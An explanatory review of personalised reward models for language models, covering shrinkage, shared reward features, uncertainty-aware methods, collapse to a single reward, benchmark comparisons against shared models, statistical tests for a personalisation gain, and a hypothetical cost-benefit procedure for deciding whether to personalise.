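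Real users would need to give more than 30 judgements, because the simulated users had no within-user variance. Suppose each choice flips at random with probability e. The correlation between choices and features is then multiplied by 1 − 2e, so detecting it equally well takes roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many judgements. A user repeats the same choice with probability a = 1 − 2e(1 − e), so (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1. The three-day repeat test of chatbot responses found 68 per cent agreement, which gives a multiplier of 1/0.36, or about 2.8, and raises 30 judgements to about 83.

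Other ways of adapting did worse with ten judgements. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two language models from 2024, predicted choices no better than chance with a user's ten earlier judgements in the prompt. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models relied on their existing criteria for a good response. In a follow-up with a simulated user who cared only about helpfulness, examples still did not help Gemini, which scored 63 per cent without any and 62 per cent with ten. Newer models may use such examples better.

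The simulated raters had also come from the same population as the new users. When the researchers drew the two groups from different populations, accuracy fell for both kinds of model, but much more for the shared one. A shared model reproduces the average taste of its raters, which a personalised model can correct for.

To get closer to human tastes, the researchers also used existing reward models as simulated users, eight on the UltraFeedback dataset and ten on the PersonalLLM dataset. They trained on all but one simulated user and adapted to the remaining one with 50 judgements. The reward-feature model matched or beat the shared model in most cases. But the researchers had removed every comparison on which two or fewer simulated users disagreed with the majority, so the results overstate the benefit on ordinary prompts.

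### Sharing data between users

Shrinkage towards a single average is the simplest way to use other people's data. If some users resemble one another, a model can do better by drawing mainly on data from similar users.

Clustering was an early method, used in the MaxMin-RLHF experiments of 2024. It gives each user their group's average, whose expected squared error is the between-user variance inside the group. For the specialists and beginners in the earlier example, a user's own average beats the population average after 0.16/0.0875 = 1.8 judgements. It takes 0.16/0.025 = 6.4 judgements to beat the group's average, because users vary less within a group. The best compromise shrinks each user's own average towards their group's average.

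If the groups are distinct, a few judgements are enough to place a user. In population B, where half the users have a choice probability of 0.9 and half have 0.1, one judgement is enough to place a user in the right group 90 per cent of the time, and three are enough 97 per cent of the time. Clustering works less well when tastes vary by degrees. Using more groups reduces the variance within each group but leaves less data for estimating its preferences.

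Another method from 2024, by Park and colleagues, trains a neural network shared by all users and a separate set of weights for each user. Barreto and colleagues tested a three-layer version, which reached 55.4 per cent accuracy with ten judgements from each new user and only 57.1 per cent with 100. They think it had too many parameters for so little data.

Methods that use shared reward features don't need to sort people into groups. PReF, Shenfeld and colleagues' method, starts from a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses. It factorises the table into user weights and features using singular value decomposition, a standard way of approximating a large table by a few underlying patterns. It then refines both by fitting the observed choices. Without the decomposition as a starting point, results varied much more between training runs.

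The method also reduces the number of questions a new user must answer. At each step it shows the user a pair of responses whose predicted preference could change most, given the remaining uncertainty about the user's weights. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random. When each user answered 40 questions, using more than six features helped little, which fits the rule that the data needed grows with the number of weights.

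Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers, who each compared two responses to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the user's weights. In the other 15 comparisons, volunteers preferred the personalised response to GPT-4o's default 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57 to 77). This is encouraging, particularly as the features came from simulated users, but it does not show that the gain came from personalisation, because some changes may have pleased nearly everybody. Giving each volunteer responses tailored to somebody else would have distinguished between these explanations.

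PReF needs several people to judge the same pair, and few public datasets provide that. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had language models supply extra judgements for PRISM, about 50 per prompt. Their results on that dataset partly measure how well the method predicts a language model's imitation of people.

### Keeping track of uncertainty

PReF describes a user by one set of weights, whether those weights rest on three judgements or 300. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, describe each user by a normal distribution instead. Their method, VRF, works as follows:

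1. An encoder turns each of the user's judgements into a normal distribution with its own mean and variance.
2. The method combines these by weighting each mean by its precision, which is one divided by its variance. If n judgements are equally precise, the combined variance is 1/n of a single one's, as with the user's own average.
3. It compares the result with a small set of typical taste profiles that all users share, and gives more weight to the closer ones. Each profile has its own reward function.
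4. It moves the predicted choice probability towards 50 per cent when the user's profiles disagree about a pair of responses.

In the last step, the predicted probability is sigmoid(μ/√(1 + πv/8)), where μ is the weighted mean of the profiles' reward differences and v is their weighted variance. If μ = 1, the prediction is 73 per cent when all the profiles agree (v = 0) and 65 per cent when v = 4.

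Lee and colleagues compared VRF with a shared reward model and several personalised models. Like VRF, VPL (variational preference learning) infers a distribution for each user, but it does so without shared profiles. PAL places each user at a point in a shared space and scores responses by their distance from it. LoRe, like PReF, combines shared reward functions. The table gives accuracy for users not in the training data. PersonalLLM's users are simulated, and its figures in the table are for its most diverse setting.

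| Method | PersonalLLM | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 90.5% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 59.7% |
| VRF | 95.1% | 61.6% |

On PersonalLLM, every personalised method except VRF did worse for new users than the shared model. The difficulty is clearest with PReF, which predicted 94.4 per cent of choices for users in the training data and 81.1 per cent for new ones. This may be because PReF's training penalises large weights, which pulls a new user's weights towards zero. Zero weights mean no preference at all, whereas the shrinkage formula pulls towards the average user, whose preferences are already a good guide on this dataset.

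On PRISM, whose judgements come from real people, VRF beat the shared model by only 1.4 points. PRISM users have 5.7 conversations on average. With so little history, even the best weighting has to rely mostly on other people's data, so we would expect a small gain. This result is weak evidence about how much the same users would gain from 50 judgements each.

VRF's measure of uncertainty also combines the effect of having few judgements with the effect of variation among a user's judgements. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a user with three consistent judgements has an uncertainty of 0.75, and a user with ten judgements spread over five styles has 0.56. More questions would help with the first user. The second may want different styles for different prompts, in which case the model needs to predict which style suits which prompt.

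### Collapse to a single reward

Some personalised models stop distinguishing between users during training. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, ICLR 2026) reports this problem in VPL, which compresses a user's earlier judgements into a latent variable, a short list of numbers that the reward model receives along with the prompt and response. Kim and Kim found that when data are sparse and the reward model is very flexible, it can learn to ignore these numbers and score responses the same way for every user.

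This happens because the training objective rewards accurate predictions but penalises any departure of a user's latent variable from a standard distribution shared by all users. If a few noisy judgements improve the predictions by less than the penalty, the model minimises its loss by giving every user the same distribution. Researchers already knew this problem as posterior collapse in variational autoencoders, the family of models on which VPL is based.

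When there is little data, a collapsed model and extreme shrinkage both treat users as average. Under shrinkage, the weight on a user's own judgements grows with each one, so the estimates for a user with a long history eventually reflect that user's preferences. A collapsed model continues to treat the user as average however many judgements they give.

To address collapse, Kim and Kim pair each real annotator with an invented "swap annotator" who makes the opposite choice every time. Training uses this relationship to guide the latent variables, which makes them harder for the model to ignore. In their experiments, the method reduced collapse and improved predictions. The same idea suggests a way to check any personalised model, by reversing all of a user's earlier choices and seeing whether the predictions change. If they hardly change, the model is not using the user's history.

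### Whether the users are diverse enough

Shared features can reflect only the tastes of users in the data. In *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, Kang (2026) tries to state exactly how diverse those users must be. In Kang's model, user u's reward for response y is w_u · φ(y), where φ(y) is the response's shared features and w_u is the user's weights on them. The learner repeatedly fits the features and weights to all the judgements so far, then samples new responses from a policy that favours high estimated rewards. Its regret is the reward users lose when the response it ranks highest for them is not their favourite.

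The condition, "decision-relevant user diversity", concerns mistakes about the features. Let g(y) be the difference between a wrong set of features and the true one, after centring both on their averages under the reference model. If the weights are right, the mistake changes user u's reward for y by w_u · g(y). The average squared change over users is

gᵀGg, where G = E_u[w_u w_uᵀ].

Users are diverse enough if every harmful mistake about the features affects their choices. A mistake is harmful if the wrong features would lead to noticeably worse recommendations even with user weights almost equal to the true ones. Formally, the average of gᵀGg over prompts and responses must stay above some fixed positive minimum for all such sets of wrong features. Kang shows that this holds if the users' weights together span the feature space.

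Kang's results assume a fixed, finite set of users whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula or its extension to more than two responses. They also assume that the learner's set of possible models is closed, bounded and includes the true model, and that each user prefers one response to each prompt over all others by at least a fixed margin. Kang proves that, with diverse users, total regret stays below a fixed limit however long learning continues. Without diversity, total regret grows at least in proportion to the logarithm of the number of rounds, for any learner whose chance of sampling each response stays within a fixed factor of the reference model's.

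Kang therefore describes diversity as both necessary and sufficient, but calling it necessary appears to add no requirement. If gᵀGg is zero, then w_u · g is zero for every user, so the mistake changes nobody's rewards and can't lead to a worse recommendation. Kang's appendix contains a general version of this argument. One lemma uses only the assumptions about the models and the margin to show that any model with worse recommendations also predicts choices worse by at least a fixed amount. A theorem shows that this property is equivalent to diversity, so diversity can't fail under Kang's assumptions. Kang's result for learning from a fixed dataset, where the chance of a wrong recommendation falls exponentially with the number of judgements, doesn't assume diversity.

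Diversity among raters does matter for serving people outside the data. Suppose every rater gives detail and warmth equal weight. Their choices depend only on the sum of the two features, which is all the model needs to serve them. A new user who likes detail and dislikes warmth cares about the difference between the two, and the model cannot learn about that difference from any number of judgements by the existing raters. This is a further reason to recruit many raters, but Kang's theorems do not cover it because they assume a fixed set of users.

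A fixed limit on regret can also be very high. Kang simulated ten users for 400,000 rounds, or about 40,000 judgements each, under three settings of the sampling policy. Most mistakes came early, but the last one came at round 102,781 in one run and at round 379,720 in another. The theory explains why learning eventually succeeds, but it gives little guidance to a developer who can ask each user only 20 questions.

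### Measuring variation and predicting choices

A precise estimate of how much users differ improves predictions for a particular user only once that user has given some judgements, because the developer uses it to decide how much weight to give them. For a user with no history, the best estimate is the average for the population, or for the user's group if the developer knows it. The mean squared error of that estimate is τ², whether or not the developer knows its value.

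Modelling how a user's preferences vary between occasions does not change which of two responses is the better choice, as long as the user's average is known and the variation is symmetrical around it. In the choice model with two covariance matrices that Krueger and colleagues describe, the user's weights on each occasion are a fresh draw around their average, so that average is still the best forecast of the next draw. Suppose a user's reward for the first response is on average 1 higher than for the second, and this difference varies between occasions with a variance of 1. The approximation that VRF uses puts the probability of choosing the first response at 70 per cent instead of 73. This prediction is more realistic, but the model should still give the first response. Modelling the variation can change the answer only when something observable, such as the type of prompt or the user's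 device, indicates which way the user's taste has moved.

Even a long personal history improves predictions of single judgements only modestly when the between-user share is low. The expected squared error for a user's next judgement is

σ² + τ² × n₀/(n + n₀).

If the total variance is 1 and differences between users account for 10 per cent of it, the expected squared error in predicting a user's next judgement is 1.00 for a new user, 0.95 after nine judgements and 0.91 after 81. It can never fall below 0.90, the within-user variance.

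## Deciding whether personalisation is worth its cost

Within-user variance limits how accurately any model can predict users' judgements, so a developer deciding whether to personalise can start from that limit. Dong and colleagues call the gap between the limit and a shared reward model's accuracy the room for personalisation. If the shared model predicts 65 per cent of judgements correctly and the limit is 85 per cent, personalisation can improve accuracy by at most 20 percentage points.

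### Finding the accuracy ceiling

Repeat agreement is usually lower than the limit on a model's accuracy. A user's earlier choice is a noisy guide to the next one, and a model that has learned which response the user favours can predict better. In population B, where every choice probability is 0.9 or 0.1, users repeat their choice 82 per cent of the time, but a model that always predicts the favoured response is right 90 per cent of the time.

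To find the range in general, let t_u = |p_u − 1/2|. The best possible prediction for user u is right with probability 1/2 + t_u, so the ceiling is 1/2 + E[t_u]. The user's chance of repeating a choice is

p_u² + (1 − p_u)² = 1/2 + 2t_u²,

so repeat agreement is a = 1/2 + 2E[t_u²]. Since t_u is never more than 1/2, 2t_u² is never more than t_u, and averaging gives a − 1/2 ≤ E[t_u]. An average is also never more than the square root of the average square, so E[t_u] ≤ √((a − 1/2)/2). Together,

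a ≤ accuracy ceiling ≤ 1/2 + √((a − 1/2)/2).

A repeat agreement of 82 per cent therefore puts the ceiling between 82 and 90 per cent. Population B is at the top of that range. A population where 64 per cent of users always make the same choice and 36 per cent are undecided is at the bottom, because nobody can predict what the undecided users will choose. For the three-day test of chatbot responses, where agreement was 68 per cent, the ceiling is between 68 and 80 per cent.

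Some of the room may have nothing to do with personal taste, because a shared model can also fail to predict what most people prefer. If many users have judged the same comparisons, the developer can check how often the majority's choice matches each user's. The room then splits into two parts:

room = (majority's accuracy − shared model's accuracy) + (ceiling − majority's accuracy).

A better shared model could recover the first bracketed term. The second is the personalisation gain, averaged over comparisons.

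### A test on three datasets

Dong and colleagues compared methods on three datasets. In P-SOUPS, simulated users want opposite things in expertise, informativeness and style. In TL;DR, real people compare summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers kept only the five annotators who had judged the most comparisons. In Personal-LLM, the users are eight existing reward models. A comparison is contested if at least one user disagrees with the others.

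| | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Contested comparisons | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| Comparisons where at least 30% of users oppose the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| How often the majority vote matches each user | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |

The share of contested comparisons does not show whether annotators disagree because their tastes differ or because their judgements are noisy. Suppose all five TL;DR annotators had identical tastes and judged every pair. They would still produce both of that dataset's disagreement figures if 42 per cent of the pairs were exact ties and each annotator picked the better summary 96 per cent of the time in the remaining pairs.

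The researchers tested eight methods, two of which do not personalise. Most of the methods used LLaMA-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The table shows accuracy with the most training data.

| Method | P-SOUPS | TL;DR | Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, no further training | 51% | 65% | 62% |
| One shared model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
| Shared model with the user's ID in the prompt | 50% | 61% | 72% |
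| Separate model for each user | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Variational preference learning (VPL) | 62% | 64% | 74% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO), which learns to predict from a user's examples | 51% | 59% | 81% |
| Personalized RM, a shared model with a learned code for each user | 86% | 68% | 88% |
| Three of the user's past judgements in the prompt | 48% | 49% | 51% |

The best personalisation method beat the shared model by 37 percentage points on P-SOUPS, 14 on Personal-LLM and 4 on TL;DR. Dong and colleagues conclude that personalisation helps more where the shared model leaves more room for improvement. Users in the two synthetic datasets are perfectly consistent, so the highest possible score is 100 per cent. That leaves room for 51 points of improvement on P-SOUPS and 26 on Personal-LLM. Real users are less consistent and would leave less room. The room for improvement on TL;DR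 is unknown because its annotators did not repeat their judgements, so their consistency can't be measured.

The TL;DR results also suggest that the shared model was not very good. The majority vote matched each annotator at least 81 per cent of the time, while the shared model's accuracy was 64 per cent. This comparison unfairly favours the vote, which includes the annotator's own choice and would match 69 per cent of choices even if all five people chose at random. Still, a better shared model might have improved accuracy on this dataset more than personalisation did.

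### Users whom the average hides

On Personal-LLM, the majority vote matches user 8, one of the eight users, only 33 per cent of the time, so a model that learns the majority's preferences matches this user's less often than a coin toss would. The breakdown by user shows how each method performs for user 8 and two others.

| Method | Average | User 2 | User 7 | User 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 72% | 82% | 58% | 35% |
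| GPO | 72% | 46% | 49% | 81% |
| Separate model for each user | 81% | 80% | 73% | 71% |
| Personalized RM | 84% | 83% | 88% | 57% |

GPO has the same average as the shared model, but it raises user 8's score by 46 points and lowers user 2's by 36. Personalized RM has the highest average and does at least as well as the shared model for all eight users, but it does worse for user 8 than a separate model would. Personalized RM learns partly from other users' judgements, which helps people with common tastes more than people with unusual ones.

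### Why studies disagree

Kang describes the evidence for personalised methods as mixed, and much of the conflict comes from the choice of baseline. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports that a personalised reward model scored 93.8 and 94.6 per cent on two test sets, where a general reward model of the same size scored 67.8 and 69.2. In *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026), a personalised ranker picked better responses than four general reward models on all nine datasets. These comparisons show that specialised training helps, but the general models had not been trained on the same users' judgements. A stricter test compares the personalised model with a shared model trained on those users' pooled judgements.

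Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, ran that test and found that the shared model often performed better.

| Dataset | Shared model | Personalised models |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM, one test comparison per user | 77.9% | 52.8–74.3% |
| PRISM, all test comparisons | 64.5% | 49.1–62.7% |
| Pref-LaMP, titles of research papers | 85.0% | 43.6–85.0% |
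| TL;DR, with simple preferences between two styles | 73.7% | 65.3–87.0% |

In the larger and more reliable PRISM test, the best personalised model trailed the shared model by less than 2 points. Lee and colleagues' VRF beat a shared model on PRISM by 1.4 points, so the two studies found small differences in opposite directions. New users in the test by Rezk and colleagues had about 15 judgements each, too few to learn much from if the between-user share is low. Personalised models did best on their version of TL;DR, where users differed in one simple way and each new user had 100 judgements.

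A reward model that predicts users' choices better does not necessarily produce better responses. Rezk and colleagues used each reward model to steer a language model by adding the reward to the language model's own score for each candidate token. They then compared the titles it generated for research papers with the researchers' own titles, using ROUGE-1, a measure of shared words. With a 7-billion-parameter language model, the unsteered titles scored 45.5. Steering with either the shared reward model or LoRe raised the score to 46.0, although the shared model predicted 85.0 per cent of choices and LoRe only 65.6 per cent. The shared reward model scored its own steered titles above the unsteered ones 99.9 per cent of the time, so developers should not use a reward model to evaluate responses it helped to produce.

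Putting the user's own past examples in the prompt scored 48.9, higher than any reward model, but it did not help the smallest language model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. Part of the gain may come from showing the model what academic titles on similar subjects look like. Testing with other researchers' examples would have shown how much of the gain was personal. In Dong and colleagues' test, past judgements in the prompt left LLaMA-2-7B close to chance, but that model had to predict choices rather than imitate someone's writing.

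Test sets for personalisation can also measure preferences that most people share. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 questions from different people. For each one, a language model wrote one response that met the asker's known requirements and another that deliberately avoided them. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 75.9 per cent of the time on its best topic. The reward models had no information about the user in the main test, so their success suggests that many of these requirements are things most people would want, although the paper presents the result as a weakness in personalisation. Human raters also scored the responses that avoided the requirements 0.3 to 0.7 points lower for general quality on a five-point scale.

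Ma and colleagues then added the user's history to the prompt, and accuracy fell. It recovered, and often rose above the original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user would probably want. So if a developer pastes raw history into a prompt and sees no gain, personalisation may still help. Ma and colleagues also say that scores on their benchmark predict how well a reward model improves a chatbot, but the rank correlations were 0.26 and 0.37 across six reward models, which could easily be chance.

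Picking the best of many responses is harder than judging a pair. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, tested 24 reward models. The top model judged 70 per cent of pairs correctly but picked the best response from a set only 49 per cent of the time.

Zhang and He (2026), in *Test-Time Personalization*, examined why this kind of selection fails. Their system writes up to 30 candidates for each request, and a reward model picks one. Quality is the candidate's similarity to what the user really wrote. With a perfect selector, it rises roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. Ordinary reward models fell far short for two reasons:

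- Some users' reward models collapsed, giving nearly the same score to every candidate. On product reviews this happened to 25 per cent of users with separate models and to nobody with the shared one. The separate models had a slightly higher average correlation with quality (0.43 against 0.40) but picked worse reviews.
- On some requests, the reward model preferred the worse candidates. For paper titles, this happened on 46 per cent of requests with the shared model and 37 per cent with separate ones.

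Their remedy is to have each user's model predict a mean μ and a variance σ² for every candidate's quality y, with the loss

½ log σ² + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

When an example's quality is hard to predict, the model can raise σ² to reduce that example's effect on μ. The log term keeps it from raising σ² everywhere. Choosing among 30 candidates this way closed 51 to 84 per cent of the gap between random choice and a perfect selector. Zhang and He tested only the 20 or 30 users with the longest histories for each task, so new users would probably gain less. Similarity to a person's own writing is also an imperfect measure of preference, since people may prefer a response to anything they would have written.

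### Testing for a benefit

A developer can also test for a personalisation gain directly. Li and Brunskill (2026), in *A Statistical Test for the Benefits of Personalizing Interventions*, start from the null hypothesis that the gain is zero:

(average outcome under the best personalised policy) − (average outcome under the best single intervention) = 0.

The test needs three things for each person: some features known in advance, the intervention the person received, and the outcome. Ideally, chance decides who receives which intervention. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the best policy or the best single intervention beforehand. If a developer finds them and measures their benefit with the same data, lucky results make the benefit look too large. Li and Brunskill avoid this as follows:

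1. Divide the people at random into six parts.
2. Use three parts to find a personalised policy and the best single intervention.
3. Use two parts to model the outcomes and the chance of receiving each intervention.
4. Estimate the difference between the policy and the single intervention on the remaining part.
5. Rotate the parts, repeat everything with new random divisions, and average the results.

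The repetition matters because the result of a single split can depend on chance. In data from a depression trial, 8 per cent of random single splits into two halves showed a significant benefit, while the researchers' own test found none. Their test also found no clear benefit from personalising prompts to finish online courses, where the estimated gain for 199,517 people was 0.18 percentage points, give or take 0.26. It did find a gain from personalising joke recommendations for 48,447 people, of 0.13 on a five-point scale.

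The test also works for chatbots if the developer compares a few fixed options, such as brief, detailed and friendly styles. The developer would assign each user a style at random, and could use the user's earlier judgements as the features and a rating as the outcome. Lenient users would add noise but no bias, because they would be equally likely to get each style. Each user should contribute only one observation, since the test assumes that observations are independent. Li and Brunskill leave very large sets of interventions, such as everything a generative model might write, to future work.

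Their guarantee against false positives also assumes that one intervention is best on average, so it does not cover two equally large groups that want opposite things, the case where personalisation can help most. A negative result applies only to the features and types of policy that the developer tried.

### What personalisation costs

Each user has to supply data. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) identifies poor performance for new users with little feedback as a persistent weakness of personalised reward models. Some methods need less data than others. On Personal-LLM, where simulated users never contradict themselves, GPO predicted 83 per cent of a new user's choices from 30 judgements, compared with 74 per cent for the shared model. Fine-tuning the shared model on the same 30 judgements lowered its accuracy to 71 per cent.

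Serving costs depend on the method. Rezk and colleagues consider reinforcement learning for each user infeasible at scale, because the developer would have to train, store and load separate weights for each one. Steering a shared model requires computing a reward for each candidate token, and choosing from 30 responses requires generating all 30. Putting examples in the prompt requires no training but makes every request longer.

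A record of someone's preferences can reveal their health, politics or religion, even if it holds only a few numbers. Dong and colleagues call for strong privacy safeguards and warn that personalisation may reinforce users' biases and deepen political polarisation.

They also introduced the term "personalisation tax" for the loss of general abilities or safety when a model adapts to individuals. To measure it, they further trained a reward model that was already good at safety and reasoning on preference data, then tested it on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models. They report declines of up to 20 per cent, but the name doesn't fully fit their detailed results.

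| Reward model | Safety after P-SOUPS | Reasoning after P-SOUPS | Safety after Personal-LLM | Reasoning after Personal-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| One shared model | 70% | 58% | 83% | 75% |
| Shared model with user IDs | 70% | 54% | 83% | 75% |
| Separate model for each user | 82% | 77% | 88% | 83% |

The shared model lost more than the separate models did, so much of the loss seems to come from training on these judgements at all, perhaps because pooled judgements from users with opposite tastes contradict one another. On TL;DR, the separate models lost nothing. A developer can measure the loss from personalisation itself by comparing a personalised model with a shared one trained on the same data. These scores measure how well reward models recognise safe answers, so the effect on a chatbot's behaviour could be larger or smaller.

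Shirali and colleagues argue for a common standard on truth and safety. Such a standard would also limit what a developer should personalise. A user who prefers to hear that a false claim is true should still get the correct answer, and a user's preference for dangerous instructions is no reason to provide them. The developer can still adapt the length, tone and level of detail of such answers while keeping the facts and refusal rules the same.

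### Options between one model and one per user

Shirali and colleagues group people into types because learning a reward for each individual is impractical with limited data. Grouping works well only when the types capture most of the between-user variance, as the example of specialists and beginners showed.

Asking users what they prefer can take less work than inferring it. Suppose the two camps in population B want brief and detailed answers, and the chatbot asks each new user once which they prefer. If the answer is as noisy as their other choices, users get the response they prefer with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Asking therefore raises this probability from 50 to 82 per cent, which is four-fifths of the possible gain. This works only if the developer knows what to ask and users can describe what they want.

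The remaining alternative is to improve the shared model, which helps new users immediately and requires no personal records. The model could also give responses that suit several tastes, such as a short answer followed by details for those who want them.

### A decision procedure

1. Set aside the prompts, or the parts of answers, that should be the same for everybody.
2. Have a panel judge the same comparisons at least twice. Calculate repeat agreement, the range for the ceiling, and how often the majority's choice suits each user.
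3. If the shared model does much worse than the majority's choice, improve it before personalising.
4. Work out the gain at which personalisation would pay for itself. Stop if that exceeds the difference between the top of the ceiling's range and the majority's accuracy.
5. Run a pilot of the cheapest promising method, with users assigned at random to the shared model, a model adapted to them, or a model adapted to somebody else. The last group shows whether the gain really comes from personalisation.
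6. Compare safety and reasoning with those of a shared model trained on the same data, and check the results for separate groups of users as well as the average.

The following figures are hypothetical. Two companies each have 100,000 users, and each user asks for 600 answers a year. Giving a user the preferred of two answers instead of the other is worth $0.05. Personalisation costs $1.60 per user per year: $0.50 for the time spent on 15 questions, $0.60 for serving, $0.20 for storage and privacy, and $0.30 for engineering and safety tests. It breaks even if it raises the share of answers that are the preferred one by 1.60/(600 × 0.05), or 5.3 percentage points.

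| | Writing assistant | Product-support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat agreement | 82% | 70% |
| Accuracy ceiling | 82–90% | 70–82% |
| Accuracy of the majority's choice | 64% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the shared model | 62% | 65% |
| Possible gain from a better shared model | 2 points | 5 points |
| Possible gain from personalisation | 18–26 points | 0–12 points |
| Gain in the pilot | 8 points | 2 points |
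| Value of that gain per user | $2.40 | $0.60 |
| Net value per user | +$0.80 | −$1.00 |

The writing assistant should personalise, provided the safety tests go well. If personalisation caused one extra harmful answer in 10,000, and each such answer did $20 of damage, the cost over a user's 600 answers would be 600 × 0.0001 × $20 = $1.20, which is more than the net gain per user.

The support assistant should not be personalised. Its panel results left room for a gain of up to 12 points, but the pilot captured too few of them. Improving the shared model by the full 5 points would be worth $1.50 per user. If that took $50,000 of engineering, or $0.50 per user, the net value would be $1.00 per user.

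Both pilots have to be large enough to distinguish a 2-point difference from an 8-point one. With one rated answer per user, about 4,800 users in each group give a 95 per cent margin of error of ±2 points.

Some of the writing assistant's users could still do much worse despite the average gain. If 90 per cent of users gain 11 points and 10 per cent lose 19, the average gain is 0.9 × 11 − 0.1 × 19 = 8 points, as in the pilot. The minority's success rate may then have fallen from 62 to 43 per cent. If the company can identify these users and return them to the shared model, the average gain rises to 9.9 points and nobody loses.

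It is difficult to identify individual users who are worse off with personalisation. With 20 test judgements from a user, the standard error of that user's accuracy is about 11 points, so many who appear worse off would appear so only by chance. The company can get a clearer answer by pooling test results for users with similar tastes, or for those whose earlier choices differ most from the majority's. It can also let anyone switch personalisation off.
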